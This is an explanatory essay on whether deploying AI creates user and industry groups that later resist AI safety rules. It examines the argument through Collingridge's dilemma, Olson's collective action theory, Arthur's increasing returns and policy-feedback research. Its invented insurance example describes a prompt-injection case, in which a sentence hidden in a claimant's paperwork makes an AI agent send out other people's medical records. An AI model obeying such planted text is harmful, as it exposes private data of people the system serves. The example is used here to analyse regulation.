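# How deploying AI creates groups that resist later safety rules

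## The claim and its four premises

According to one argument about AI regulation, people, firms and governments that come to rely on AI will block or weaken safety rules that could have passed earlier. Deployment here means putting an AI system into use by the public, firms or governments, as opposed to developing or testing it. A safety rule is a binding public requirement meant to reduce harm from AI. If the argument is right, there is reason to regulate early or deploy slowly, even while current systems do little damage.

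Suppose a company that processes insurance claims uses an AI agent, a program that works through long tasks by itself, to do the first reading of every claim. The agent has access to the company's files and email. The company stops hiring junior assessors, retrains the senior ones to check the agent's work, and signs contracts that promise clients an answer in one day instead of six. Two years later, researchers find that a sentence hidden in a claimant's paperwork can make the agent send out other people's medical records. The government proposes to withdraw the underlying model until its developer has fixed the fault. This rule would not have affected the company before it bought the agent, but now the company would have to break its contracts and look for assessors when nobody has been training new ones. The managing director calls the trade association, which calls the ministry, and the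 final rule exempts existing customers for three years.

The argument behind this story has four premises:

1. The stake: deployment gives some groups benefits, or leads them to invest in using AI.
2. The cost: a later safety rule would take some of that away from them.
3. The voice: these groups organise, and lawmakers listen.
4. The counterfactual: a rule therefore fails, or passes in a weaker form, that would have passed had deployment been slower or later.

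The company has a stake in keeping the agent. If the agent were removed, the company would lose the faster service and could not recover the money and effort it has already spent, which are a sunk investment. A constituency is a group that shares a stake of this kind and has some means of acting on it politically.

### Why the counterfactual carries the weight

Without the counterfactual, the argument is only that people with something to lose lobby to keep it. That is also true of milk quotas and parking permits, so it doesn't depend on anything specific to AI. The insurance story, as told, doesn't support a stronger claim. The ministry might have granted the exemption anyway to please the developer, and the rule might never have been proposed without two years of use in which to find the fault.

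For any given rule there are four possibilities, and only one of them is the claim:

| | Fast deployment: the rule passes intact | Fast deployment: the rule fails or passes weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Slow deployment: the rule would have passed | Timing made no difference | Deployment cost the rule its chance, as the claim holds |
| Slow deployment: the rule would have failed | Deployment helped the rule | The rule lacked support either way |

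A report that angry users defeated a bill fits the claim, but it fits equally well with the bill never having had enough votes to pass. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether the bill would have passed with less deployment, which no one can observe. The evidence therefore has to be indirect, such as whether similar rules passed in places with different levels of use, or how a group's position on a rule changed after its members adopted the product.

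The claim also compares the odds that a rule is adopted. Suppose a rule would have had a 40% chance under slow deployment and has a 25% chance under fast deployment. Fast deployment has then hurt the rule's chances, even though the rule would probably have failed either way. A single case therefore can't prove or disprove the claim.

Deployment may also help the case for safety rules by creating an opposing constituency, a group that AI harms or alarms and that therefore presses for rules. In November 2026, well after AI had come into wide use, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced a new legislative plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). An outline is far from a law, but its date counts against any version of the claim in which the chance to legislate simply shrinks as use grows.

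### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, made a well-known earlier version of the argument about acting too late. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he argued that societies face a dilemma. While a technology is young, they can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

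Collingridge called a technology in the later condition entrenched. He defined control cost as the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that has turned out to be mistaken. In case studies that included nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle, he linked high control costs to long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure. These factors can make a technology hard to change even when nobody lobbies to keep it. If half a country's electricity came from one reactor design, a minister could not shut every plant next week, even with no opponents. Collingridge also saw obstacles closer to politics. As Genus and Stirling recount, he thought that competition narrows the options that firms and states will consider, and that experts tend to serve the large organisations that commission their work.

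Edward Parson's UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates the later half of the dilemma in terms of people, arguing that "constituencies that have accreted around the technology" obstruct control. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes the same tension as a race between policymakers who are learning and an industry gaining political power. The claim about AI concerns only this human part of entrenchment, so it is narrower than Collingridge's dilemma, which also covers cases where late control is expensive even though nobody objects.

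The early half of the dilemma is a problem for the claim, because if nobody can identify the harms before wide use, there was no earlier chance to pass a rule against them. In the insurance case, the fault came to light only after two years, so lawmakers could not have passed a ban aimed at that fault in year zero. The claim therefore requires either a harm that somebody could foresee or a general rule, such as a duty to test, that lawmakers could justify without knowing which fault the tests would find.

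Parson gives reasons to doubt both halves in their strict form. New technologies often do damage through familiar mechanisms, so people can understand the harm early. A new engine, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists understand. Regulation also often succeeds later. Advocates of pollution rules tend to lose the first round or two and then win, because growing use makes the harm harder to dismiss while engineers make the remedy cheaper. Countries cleaned up cars only after putting millions of dirty ones on the road. That history is evidence against the counterfactual, since the rules passed after the constituency of drivers and carmakers had grown.

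The same article contains two qualifications that favour the claim. First, control has come more slowly, and with more conflict, where scientists discovered a new kind of harm in products already in large-scale use, as with smog from car exhausts and ozone damage from chlorofluorocarbons. In those cases, honest scientific doubt mixed with arguments from those who had money at stake. Second, catching up late counts as success only if nothing irreversible has happened in the meantime. Parson also lists AI among the technologies so diffuse that one name covers many different risks, and he considers such technologies hard to control. On this evidence, acting late seldom makes control impossible, but it may well make it slower and weaker, and for some harms a delay of several years would matter.

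### Who organises

The voice premise needs an explanation of why some groups act on their interests and others do not. The standard one comes from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily pursue it together, even if all of them are rational and would gain. Scholars had commonly assumed that such people would band together. When a campaign defeats a rule, everyone the rule would have burdened benefits, whether or not they contributed, so each of them does best by letting others contribute.

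This temptation grows with the size of the group. If *n* identical members share a total benefit *B*, and a successful campaign costs *C*, one member has reason to pay for the whole campaign only if *B*/*n* is greater than *C*. Suppose a rule would cost the group it burdens $100 million, and a $5 million campaign would stop it. If the group is two firms, each would save $50 million, so either would pay for the campaign alone. With ten firms, each would save $10 million, which is still more than the campaign costs. With a million users, each would save only $100, so none has reason to pay for it. Olson's later dictionary entry, *collective action* (2008), uses the same progression from two to ten to a million. It adds that members of a small group can bargain with one another over shares, because each can see what the others do.

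This is the contrast between concentrated interests, where a few parties each have a large stake, and diffuse interests, where many parties each have a small one. Olson supported it with figures on American lobbying. Of 1,247 organisations that had filed under the lobbying laws of the 1940s, 825 represented business. Of 421 trade associations in metal products, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Olson concluded that a single industry tends to have outsized power over questions that matter mainly to itself, but that business as a whole is a large, scattered group with as much trouble organising as any other.

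Large groups can act if they already have an organisation for some other purpose. Olson's main example was the American Medical Association, which doctors joined for its journals and for help in malpractice suits. Its political power was a by-product of those services. In the invented case, the insurance company gets its hearing through a trade association that existed long before the agent.

Olson's account implies that, within the supposed AI constituency, a handful of large developers will organise easily, but millions of individual users will stay quiet unless an existing body speaks for them or a developer pays for the campaign. The people a safety rule protects, such as the claimants whose records might leak, are usually a diffuse group too.

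But that imbalance between developers and the public exists before deployment too. Olson's theory therefore explains why industries often beat the public, though it doesn't by itself explain why they would win more often later. For that to happen, deployment has to change the balance, either by creating new concentrated interests, such as a firm that has rebuilt its whole business around one model, or by giving the old ones more money and more voters whose interests they can cite.

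### Five kinds of safety rule

What a constituency stands to lose depends on which rule the government proposes. Safety rules for AI come in five kinds:

- A withdrawal takes a system already in use off the market, or restricts access to it. *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A Commission spokesman confirmed in September 2026, after incidents involving agents from the US developer OpenAI, that it could use this power "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.
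- A limit on behaviour forbids particular functions or uses and leaves the rest alone. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine forbidden practices. The newest, in force from December 2026, covers systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.
- A test before release puts an evaluation between the developer and the public. The Commission gained the power to evaluate models before release on 2 August 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.
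- A limit on training restricts what developers may build in the first place. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, analyses a ban on training runs that use more than a set amount of computing power.
- A duty to disclose obliges developers to hand over information. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a US bill under which the makers of the most advanced models would have to report dangerous capabilities.

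A withdrawal would badly hurt the insurance company. A duty to disclose would cost it next to nothing, and it might even welcome the information. A limit on behaviour would hurt it only if it uses the forbidden function. A limit on training would leave its present agent running. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley and wants governments to keep the option of restraint, recommends letting people keep using existing systems, partly because this reduces political opposition. The limit on training would hurt developers, as well as investors who have built data centres because they expect better models.

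The claim should be strongest for withdrawals, where users have the most to lose, and weakest for rules about models that nobody has deployed yet. Evidence that users would resist a withdrawal doesn't show that they would also resist a testing requirement.

### What the claim leaves out

Three other things can make late regulation fail, and each calls for a different remedy.

The claim about deployment differs from regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Capture presupposes that the agency exists and has powers, whereas the claim is mostly about whether lawmakers grant those powers at all, and it involves users and workers as well as firms. Capture can even produce more rules. Callander points out that early entrants may lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach and keep rivals out.

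The claim covers only the extra resistance that deployment creates. Some lobbying would happen anyway, because a developer that expects large profits has reason to fight a rule before it has any customers. The two are hard to separate in practice, because revenue from customers pays for lobbyists. One can still ask whether the same firm took the same position before launch, and whether its customers added anything to the opposition that its money could not have bought. Barnett separates the two, rating the influence of AI companies as reversible and society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse.

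Technical irreversibility depends on what a government can physically do. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Barnett puts the weights of the leading openly released models at about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, but running it takes only a few. Normal training also leaves many copies on many machines, and no one has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted them all. Barnett therefore rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even a parliament that voted unanimously for a recall would face this difficulty, so a failed recall is not in itself evidence that a constituency resisted it. Conversely, a model that runs only on its developer's servers is technically easy to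 switch off, but political resistance may make doing so very hard.

### When resistance is justified

The four premises can all hold even if the rule is bad. A constituency that defeats a bad rule benefits everyone, and its members may know things that the regulator does not. Parson observes that the main effects of an innovation are usually benefits, and that these tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while the harms tend to be diffuse, delayed and collective. A regulator learns of the harms through accident reports and research but may hardly see the benefits. In the insurance case, the ministry has a file on the leaked records but none on the families who could repair a burned kitchen five days sooner.

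The same pattern makes users poor judges of harm to other people. The company's managers can say exactly what the agent saves them, but they have no special knowledge of how a leaked medical record harms a claimant, and little reason to find out. Their protest therefore deserves much more weight as evidence of the benefits a rule would destroy than of the harms it would prevent.

Deployment can also make a later rule harder to justify even if nobody lobbies against it. Some of the losses from withdrawing the agent exist only because the company reorganised itself around it. In year zero, the company had no one-day contracts to break and could still find junior assessors to hire. A regulator who weighs harms and benefits honestly in year two has to count those losses, because people would bear them, and may decide against a rule that would have been right two years earlier.

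## Increasing returns: how wide use makes a technology hard to leave

A technology can become harder to leave as more people use it, even if the technology itself doesn't change. Economists say a technology has increasing returns when each adoption makes the next more attractive. A telephone, for example, becomes more useful to its owner as more of their friends get one. If AI has increasing returns, a rule that takes a system away will be harder on its users after years of wide use than it would have been at the start.

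### Arthur's model of two technologies

The standard model comes from the economist W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In it, two technologies, A and B, improve as more people adopt them. People arrive one at a time, in random order, and each chooses once. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each person's payoff from a technology is the value they personally put on it, plus a gain for every earlier adopter.

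Suppose someone values A at 4 and B at 10, and gains 0.5 for each person who has already made the same choice. If *a* people have chosen A and *b* have chosen B, this person chooses A when 4 + 0.5*a* is greater than 10 + 0.5*b*, which means A must lead by more than 6/0.5 = 12 adopters. In general, someone who prefers B by *p* and gains *g* per fellow adopter chooses A once A's lead exceeds *p*/*g*.

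Once A leads by 13 adopters, even people who prefer B choose A. People who prefer A choose it too, so every new adopter adds to the lead. This is lock-in, the point after which adopters keep choosing an option even if another would have served them better.

Now let the other half of the population be the mirror image, valuing A at 10 and B at 4. B then locks in if it gets 13 ahead. Between these two limits, A's lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, like a gambler's winnings on a fair coin. An online appendix, *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, works through this version. The chance that A wins is its distance from B's limit divided by the distance between the limits. From a level start that is 13/26, or 50%. If the first six people all happen to prefer A, which has a 1 in 64 chance, it becomes 19/26, or 73%. Neither the technologies nor anyone's tastes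 have changed, only the order in which people turned up. On average the contest is over after 169 arrivals. (These figures assume that anyone facing an exact tie follows their own taste.)

An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), gives the simpler example of an island where everybody gets a car at about the same time and may drive on either side of the road. Once one side has a clear lead, everyone drives on that side, and something as small as a dog running into the road may have decided which.

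In the model, a government that waits while A's lead grows also needs a larger subsidy. When A is 13 ahead, a subsidy of just over 0.5 is enough to bring the next B-lover back to B, but it has to exceed 44 when A is 100 ahead.

However, that 44 is what a person would lose by choosing B alone. Suppose the gain of 0.5 comes from being compatible with other current users, everybody uses A, and the government moves everybody to B on the same day. The B-lovers are then 6 better off and the A-lovers 6 worse off. A rule that applies to everyone can therefore end lock-in with much smaller losses than switching alone, depending on where the increasing returns come from.

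### Where the returns come from in AI

Arthur identified four sources of increasing returns, which are set-up costs, learning, coordination and expectations. The political scientist Pierson later applied them to government in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000).

Set-up costs give people a reason to stay with an option they have already paid to start using. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, list what a company builds around an AI model: workflows, prompt libraries, software tools, and fine-tuning, which is further training on the company's own data. A company that switches to a different model has to redo much of this work.

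People get more out of a tool as they practise with it. Using AI may also make it harder to work without it, because practice with the tool can replace practice without it. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes a loop in which people who rely on AI practise less on their own, so their independent skill weakens and using AI becomes still more attractive.

Coordination is the gain from doing what others do. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* gives the example of a railway gauge, which is more useful to a railway if connecting lines use it too. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI models to outside data and software, is a similar case in AI. The US developer Anthropic released it in late 2024, and the major providers adopted it within twelve months, according to Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*. Every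 program that supports the protocol makes agents more useful, which gives the makers of other programs a reason to support it. A common standard also makes it easier to replace one developer's model with another's, so coordination probably ties people to agents in general more than to any one agent.

People back the option they expect to win. An insurer that expects its rivals to promise answers in one day has a reason to buy an AI agent before any customer asks for one. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) describes a related trap, in which people who would rather check AI's work stop checking it because they fall behind once most others have stopped.

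If a government withdraws a system from everyone at once, coordination and expectations give users much less reason to resist, because nobody has to give up a system that others still use. Set-up costs and lost skills remain, because each company has to rebuild its own tools and each worker has to relearn the job. Resistance should therefore come mainly from those who have reorganised their work around the system, and much less from people who use it because everyone else does.

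### The objection from Liebowitz and Margolis

Other economists doubted that harmful lock-in is common. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis pointed out that an early choice may stick and still be as good as any other, or may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. They saw a market failure only where a better option was known and achievable but people still didn't get it. They argued that this is rare, because whoever owns the better option can profit by helping people switch to it.

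Liebowitz and Margolis illustrated this with another of Arthur's examples, in which the first adopter of technology A gets a payoff of 10 and the first adopter of B gets only 4, but B's payoff grows faster as more people adopt it. Arthur expected everyone to choose A. Liebowitz and Margolis turned the two technologies into two towns competing for firms, each with a single landowner. If 100 firms will eventually come, town A's owner can profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting them, and town B's owner up to 2,090. B's owner can therefore outbid A's, pay the early arrivals to put up with a half-empty town, and recover the money in rent. The owner of a patent on a technology can do much the same.

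Sony launched its Betamax home video recorder in April 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, the American company RCA began selling machines in the rival VHS format, which could record for four hours, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. This is only one case, and Sony's lead was short, but it shows that a product people prefer can overcome a head start.

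For AI, the objection is convincing when applied to the choice between models. Each developer owns its model and gains from taking a rival's customers, so it has reason to cut prices and help those customers switch. Burnat and Davidson are right that moving a deeply integrated system costs something, though they don't measure how much. If a comparable model is available, withdrawing one model should be expensive and inconvenient for most customers, but manageable.

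Working without AI is different because nobody owns it. No company holds a patent on reading insurance claims by hand, so none could pay the first thousand insurers to go back to it and recover the money later. An employer could keep training junior assessors as a precaution, but they may then leave for a competitor that paid nothing for their training. The mechanism that Liebowitz and Margolis relied on is therefore weak for working without AI, the alternative that would matter most if a rule removed a whole class of systems.

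### Models and evidence of lock-in to AI

*Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) presents a mathematical model of how people adopt AI and give it up. In this model, people can adopt AI freely, but to go back they must rebuild the skill they lost, which is harder the longer they have used AI. They may therefore keep using AI under conditions in which they would not have adopted it. Suppose an expert earns 100 a day alone and 110 with AI, and so adopts it. Some years later the price of AI rises, and the expert earns only 90 with it. The expert would have rejected AI on those terms at the start, but can now earn only 60 alone, and so keeps using it.

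In the same model, whether a group can go back to working without AI depends on how skilled the non-users and recent adopters are, not on how many people use AI. For example, if 90% of staff in each of two industries use AI, but the remaining 10% are still experts in only one of them, only that industry could easily go back.

These results come from equations, and the evidence for the main assumption is thin. According to the paper, studies of earlier technologies have often measured reduced learning, or worse performance while people use a tool, but more rarely the loss of skills people already had. The paper on coevolution also presents a model, and it includes an opposing force. As AI-assisted work becomes more alike, original work becomes scarcer and pays better, which discourages further use of AI. Hila's paper is also theoretical and contains no data. In it, lock-in can break down if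 unchecked errors accumulate until nobody can tell good work from bad.

Burnat and Davidson model how lock-in affects safety. A customer that can't credibly threaten to leave gains less from finding faults, so it monitors less, and the developer then has less reason to fix them. In their worked example, high switching costs leave the customer with a tenth of its full power to get compensation or redress, and the chance of harm is 37%. When lower switching costs raise that power to half, the chance falls to 27%. Strong enough independent audits bring the chance of harm to zero at any level of switching cost. The numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that dependence may make customers worse at policing a developer even as it gives them more reason to oppose a rule that would interrupt their supply.

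Gamba and colleagues offer evidence from four histories of earlier software that acted for its users. Email volunteers once kept shared lists of abusive senders, with known criteria and a procedure for getting off the list. From the mid-2000s, filters trained on the private data of large email providers took over. Inboxes improved a great deal, but the organised ways to challenge a filter's decisions collapsed. In 2019, Google announced a redesign of its Chrome browser that limited what ad blockers could do. The Firefox browser kept the older design, and full ad blocking still works there.

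The four histories support the idea that alternatives can decline while a product improves, and that they are hard to rebuild unless somebody has kept one running. The histories give weaker support to the claim that deployment creates groups that resist later safety rules, because it was the companies controlling the infrastructure that closed off the alternatives. None of the four cases shows users fighting to keep a dangerous product.

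### Why politics may be worse than markets

Lock-in makes a rule more burdensome for users, but that doesn't mean they will defeat it. Pierson's article partly explains why they might, by arguing that politics is even more prone to increasing returns than markets are. He gave four reasons.

The first is that political action is mostly collective. A campaign that narrowly fails to pass or block a bill may get nothing, so people join when they expect enough others to join. Starting an organisation takes a lot of money and effort, but keeping it going takes less. Pierson cited research by Theda Skocpol on American voluntary associations that had at some point enrolled more than 1% of the population (or half that, for groups open to one sex). Of 40 founded before 1900, 19 stayed above that mark for at least five decades. This helps explain why an industry's advantage can grow with time, which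 Olson's theory of groups did not. An industry that has built a lobbying organisation to fight one rule can fight the next with less money and effort.

Politics also involves many institutions. A dissatisfied customer can go elsewhere, but laws bind even people who dislike them, and everyone plans around them. If a health service pays hospitals on the assumption that AI writes the patient notes, a hospital that prefers human typists can't simply opt out.

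Those who hold power can also use it to change the rules in their favour, so a small advantage may become a large one. The Model Context Protocol may turn out to be an example. Anthropic has given it to a new body, the Agentic AI Foundation, whose governing board consists of platform providers. Gamba and colleagues note that organisations representing users or the public have no formal standing there, but consider its decisions still open to challenge.

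Pierson's last reason is that politics is opaque. A shop that stocks the wrong goods soon sees its sales fall, but a legislature that rejects a testing rule may never learn which accidents the rule would have prevented. People also tend to fit the evidence they do get into what they already believe.

Pierson also argued that mistakes are harder to correct in politics than in markets, because political institutions face little competition, politicians have short time horizons, and most legislatures make it easier to block a change than to pass one. He was partly answering Liebowitz and Margolis, who had argued that far-sighted investors can correct bad choices in markets. Even if they can, Pierson replied, nobody can patent a better political institution and profit from it.

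Pierson argued from theory and from other scholars' histories, and he didn't measure how often political lock-in occurs. Some of his points apply equally before and after deployment. For example, procedures that make laws hard to pass would obstruct an AI safety rule at either time, so they can't explain why it would do worse later. Increasing returns can also favour regulation. A safety agency set up early would have its own staff, procedures and allies, and firms would have arranged their business around its requirements, so a later government would struggle to abolish it.

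## Policy feedback: how policies create their own supporters

Policy feedback is the effect a policy has on its own later politics. When a government starts paying pensions to veterans, for example, veterans gain a reason to organise and may then press for larger pensions. Researchers on feedback study how people who have a benefit become a group that fights for it, which bears directly on the voice premise.

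The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935, in a book about the tariff revision of 1929–30, that "new policies create a new politics". For decades afterward, most political scientists explained policies by elections and lobbying, and seldom studied how a policy affected later elections and lobbying. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) drew together the research that had begun to examine these effects.

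Pierson distinguished two ways a policy can change politics. Resource effects give people means of political action, such as money, free time or access to officials, and a reason to use them. Interpretive effects change how people understand their situation, including what they regard as normal, what they believe they are owed and whom they blame when something goes wrong.

Resource effects can get around the problem Olson identified. Older Americans are a large, scattered group of the kind he expected to stay unorganized. But public health benefits for them were poor, and the American Association of Retired Persons (AARP) attracted members by selling them insurance. After Congress created Medicare, the public insurance program for people over 65, AARP sold policies that filled its gaps. People joined for the insurance, and their membership supported a lobby for the elderly that Pierson considered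 unmatched in any other country. In Sweden, the government let trade unions run the unemployment funds, which gave workers a private reason to join a union.

Interpretive effects depend on what people notice. Drawing on fellow political scientist Douglas Arnold, Pierson argued that voters react to a policy only if they see an outcome and can trace it to a government decision. For example, a steel producer knows how a tariff affects profits, but a shopper who pays a little more for a saucepan seldom thinks of trade policy.

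Safety rules for AI differ in how easily people can notice their effects and trace them to a government decision. If a government orders a developer to switch off an agent, every customer notices and knows whom to blame. If it limits training, few users will miss the better model they never saw. The people whom rules protect have trouble tracing harm to the lack of a rule. A claimant whose medical record has leaked, for example, can hardly connect the leak to a testing requirement that parliament rejected three years earlier.

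### Veterans and pensioners

Theda Skocpol's *Protecting Soldiers and Mothers* (1992) follows the pensions that the US government paid to Union veterans after the Civil War. Veterans organised in earnest to demand further improvements only after Congress had made the pensions more generous. The Grand Army of the Republic, the largest veterans' organisation, gained members as the pensions grew. It set up a committee in Washington to lobby Congress and the Pension Bureau, which became one of the largest federal agencies. Much of the pressure therefore came after the benefit, as the voice premise requires.

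The same pensions also created opponents. Middle-class reformers saw them as a scandalous case of politicians buying votes. Veterans kept their pensions, but in Skocpol's account the programme's reputation helped to hold back broader federal social spending until the New Deal of the 1930s.

Social Security, the federal old-age pension that Congress created in 1935, shows the change in individual behaviour more clearly. During the Second World War the programme faced strong opposition and had few beneficiaries to defend it, so the officials who ran it did much of the defending. Its constituency grew later. Andrea Louise Campbell studied this growth in detail before writing *Policy makes Politics* (Campbell, 2012), a review of research on how existing policies shape the public's behaviour.

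Campbell found that Social Security gave older people more income and, by letting them retire, more free time. Because their income now depended on government decisions, they followed politics more closely. The programme also made them a recognisable group that parties and interest groups could mobilise. When politicians proposed cuts to Social Security and Medicare in the 1980s and 1990s, older people sent surges of letters to their representatives, which no other age group did, and helped defeat the cuts.

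Richer people usually take more part in politics than poorer people, but Campbell found that poorer pensioners were more likely than richer ones to vote, contact officials or give money to campaigns with Social Security in mind, because it made up more of their income. This supports the idea that the size of a person's stake matters, but a large stake isn't enough by itself. Americans on cash welfare also depend heavily on the government, yet they take less part in politics than one would otherwise expect. Joe Soss, who studied them, attributed this to their treatment by caseworkers with wide discretion over payments, which led them to conclude that government would not listen.

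Pierson also described a form of lock-in that does not depend on anyone campaigning for the policy. Social Security uses the contributions of today's workers to pay today's pensioners. If the government moved everyone to private savings accounts, one generation of workers would have to pay for both their parents' retirement and their own. In Pierson's view, this made any major privatisation unthinkable under President Reagan. Britain had no mature scheme of the same kind, and Margaret Thatcher's government achieved a large shift to private pensions.

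This kind of lock-in often causes no open conflict, because nobody proposes the alternative. Suppose a health ministry knows that its hospitals can no longer schedule operations without a certain AI system. It may never draft an order to withdraw the system, so the hospitals would have nothing to protest, and a researcher who looked only for lobbying campaigns would find none. The rule would fail because of deployment, as the claim predicts, but the voice premise would be false.

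### When policies lose their supporters

Policy feedback can build support for the existing arrangement, which is called self-reinforcing feedback, or opposition to it, which is called self-undermining feedback. Scholars first studied the self-reinforcing kind and have more recently paid attention to the self-undermining kind, as *Policy feedback and pathways* (Daugbjerg and Kay, 2020) recounts.

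In a 2015 article, Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver describe three ways a policy can undermine its own support. It may impose unexpected losses on groups that are already organised. Politicians may find it worthwhile to draw voters' attention to the losses it causes, since people tend to mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain. New alternatives may also appear, giving people who had put up with the policy something else to support.

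The European Union's policy on biofuels, which are made from crops such as rapeseed and oil palm, shows how unexpected losses can turn a policy's supporters against it. In 2009 the EU required 10% of the energy used in transport to come from renewable sources by 2020, and biofuels were expected to supply most of it. Farmers wanted the new market, fuel producers wanted the sales, and many environmentalists hoped for lower emissions. Then evidence grew that fuel crops were displacing food crops. This raised food prices and led farmers elsewhere to clear forest and grassland, which released carbon. Environmental and development groups that had backed biofuels turned against them.

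The farmers and producers did not turn against the policy. In 2012 the European Commission proposed that fuels from food crops should count for no more than 5 percentage points of the 10% target. Companies that had built refineries because of the earlier policy objected, and the law that the EU adopted in 2015 set the limit at 7 points. The political scientist Grace Skogstad treats the case as an example of both kinds of feedback.

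The biofuels case partly supports the claim about AI. The EU corrected its policy after the harm became known, but the correction was weaker than the Commission had proposed, and those who had already invested in biofuels resisted it most. Supporters who wanted lower emissions had no reason to keep backing biofuels once they doubted that the fuels would reduce emissions. AI's supporters might divide similarly, between people who favour it because they think it does good and companies that have rebuilt their operations around it. Evidence of harm should sway the first group more easily than the second.

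A regulation can undermine itself by uniting its opponents. Pierson cites David Vogel's history of American business in the early 1970s, when Congress passed environmental and consumer laws that applied across many industries. Executives who had lobbied for their own industry discovered a common interest and founded or revived general business organisations such as the Business Roundtable. A broad AI rule passed early might likewise create organised opposition that deployment alone had not yet produced.

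### How large the effects are

Histories like these show that feedback can happen, but scholars may have picked them because it did. Pierson wrote in 1993 that nobody knew how common feedback effects on interest groups were. In *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, Galvin and Thurston warn that a policy doesn't automatically create its own defenders. Some policies never take hold, and others unravel. In *When and How New Policy Creates New Politics*, Jacobs and Mettler draw on the Affordable Care Act, the American health reform of 2010, to argue that feedback is far from universal and that other influences can offset it.

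*Policy Feedback Effects on Mass Publics* (Larsen, 2019) collects 65 published studies of how particular policies affect ordinary people's political attitudes or behaviour. The studies contain 578 estimates, and for 451 of them Larsen could divide the estimated effect by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if this ratio is above 1.96. The median was 1.62, so most of these estimates were not statistically significant.

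Larsen could put 94 of the estimates on a common scale, where the average effect was 0.13 and the largest was 0.73. An effect of 0.13 means that when the policy measure differed by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the political outcome differed by 0.13 of a standard deviation. If people took part in an average of three political activities a year, with a standard deviation of two, that would be about a quarter of an activity. Effects on participation were larger than effects on general political attitudes by roughly 0.1, which agrees with what Campbell had concluded from reading the studies. Larsen found no sign that people reacted more strongly to policies they had experienced personally.

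These figures may be too high or too low. Most of the studies compared people at a single moment, so they can't easily separate a policy's effects on the public from what the public already wanted. Journals may also be more likely to publish studies that find an effect, which would inflate the average. On the other hand, a study may fail to find a statistically significant effect because its sample was too small, even if the effect exists.

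Studies with better designs also give mixed results. In 2008 Oregon expanded Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, and used a lottery to decide who could get it. The economists Katherine Baicker and Amy Finkelstein found that the expansion raised turnout in that year's presidential election by about 7%, but the increase soon faded.

Larsen's review casts doubt on whether millions of individual users will defend AI merely because they benefit from it. He included only studies of individuals, so the review has no bearing on firms, trade associations or professional bodies. Olson's theory and the history of the Grand Army both suggest that organisations matter more, but no one has measured policy feedback on organisations as systematically as feedback on individuals.

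### Policies that last without defenders

If policies create their own supporters, they should be hard to remove. To test how long policies last, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected more than 800 state policies that American voters had decided by referendum since 1900. Each vote was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. A measure that gets 50.5% is probably much like one that gets 49.5%, but only the first becomes law. Comparing measures that barely passed with those that barely failed, many years later, is therefore close to running an experiment in which policies are adopted at random.

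Policies that narrowly passed were 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later than those that narrowly failed, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, a Stanford IRiSS page about his dissertation. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that failed. Many of the failed policies passed within the first few years or decades, but the gap hardly closed after that. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in smaller samples of foreign referendums and of legislation.

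Freitas-Groff found that fading attention best explained this persistence. A referendum takes place when interest in an issue is unusually high. Afterwards interest falls, and few people care enough to reopen the question, whichever side won. Although the pattern looks like strong evidence for self-reinforcing feedback, he found no evidence that people changed their minds after a policy passed or that policies built their own support.

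Some of his other results also fit badly with the idea that beneficiaries keep policies alive. The gap was much the same for policies on different subjects and with different costs to the public purse. It was smaller for measures that directly affected more people. If large groups of beneficiaries were protecting policies from repeal, one would expect it to be larger. (The comparison isn't perfect, since a measure that matters to many people may also have a better chance of passing at a second attempt, which would shrink the gap too.)

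So the survival or absence of a policy can't count as evidence that anyone fought to keep things that way. If a state has no testing rule for AI ten years after voters narrowly rejected one, the companies and users who gained from its absence may have defeated every later attempt to pass one, or nobody may have tried again. To support the voice premise, a case needs evidence that an identifiable group acted and that lawmakers responded.

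The study also strengthens the case for acting early. A rule that narrowly fails today is much less likely to be in force in 20 years than one that narrowly passes, even if no constituency ever forms against it. Someone who wants early regulation could therefore drop the voice premise and still argue that missing a chance to regulate is a serious loss. But that argument would apply equally to rules on any subject, and would give no reason to slow the deployment of AI.

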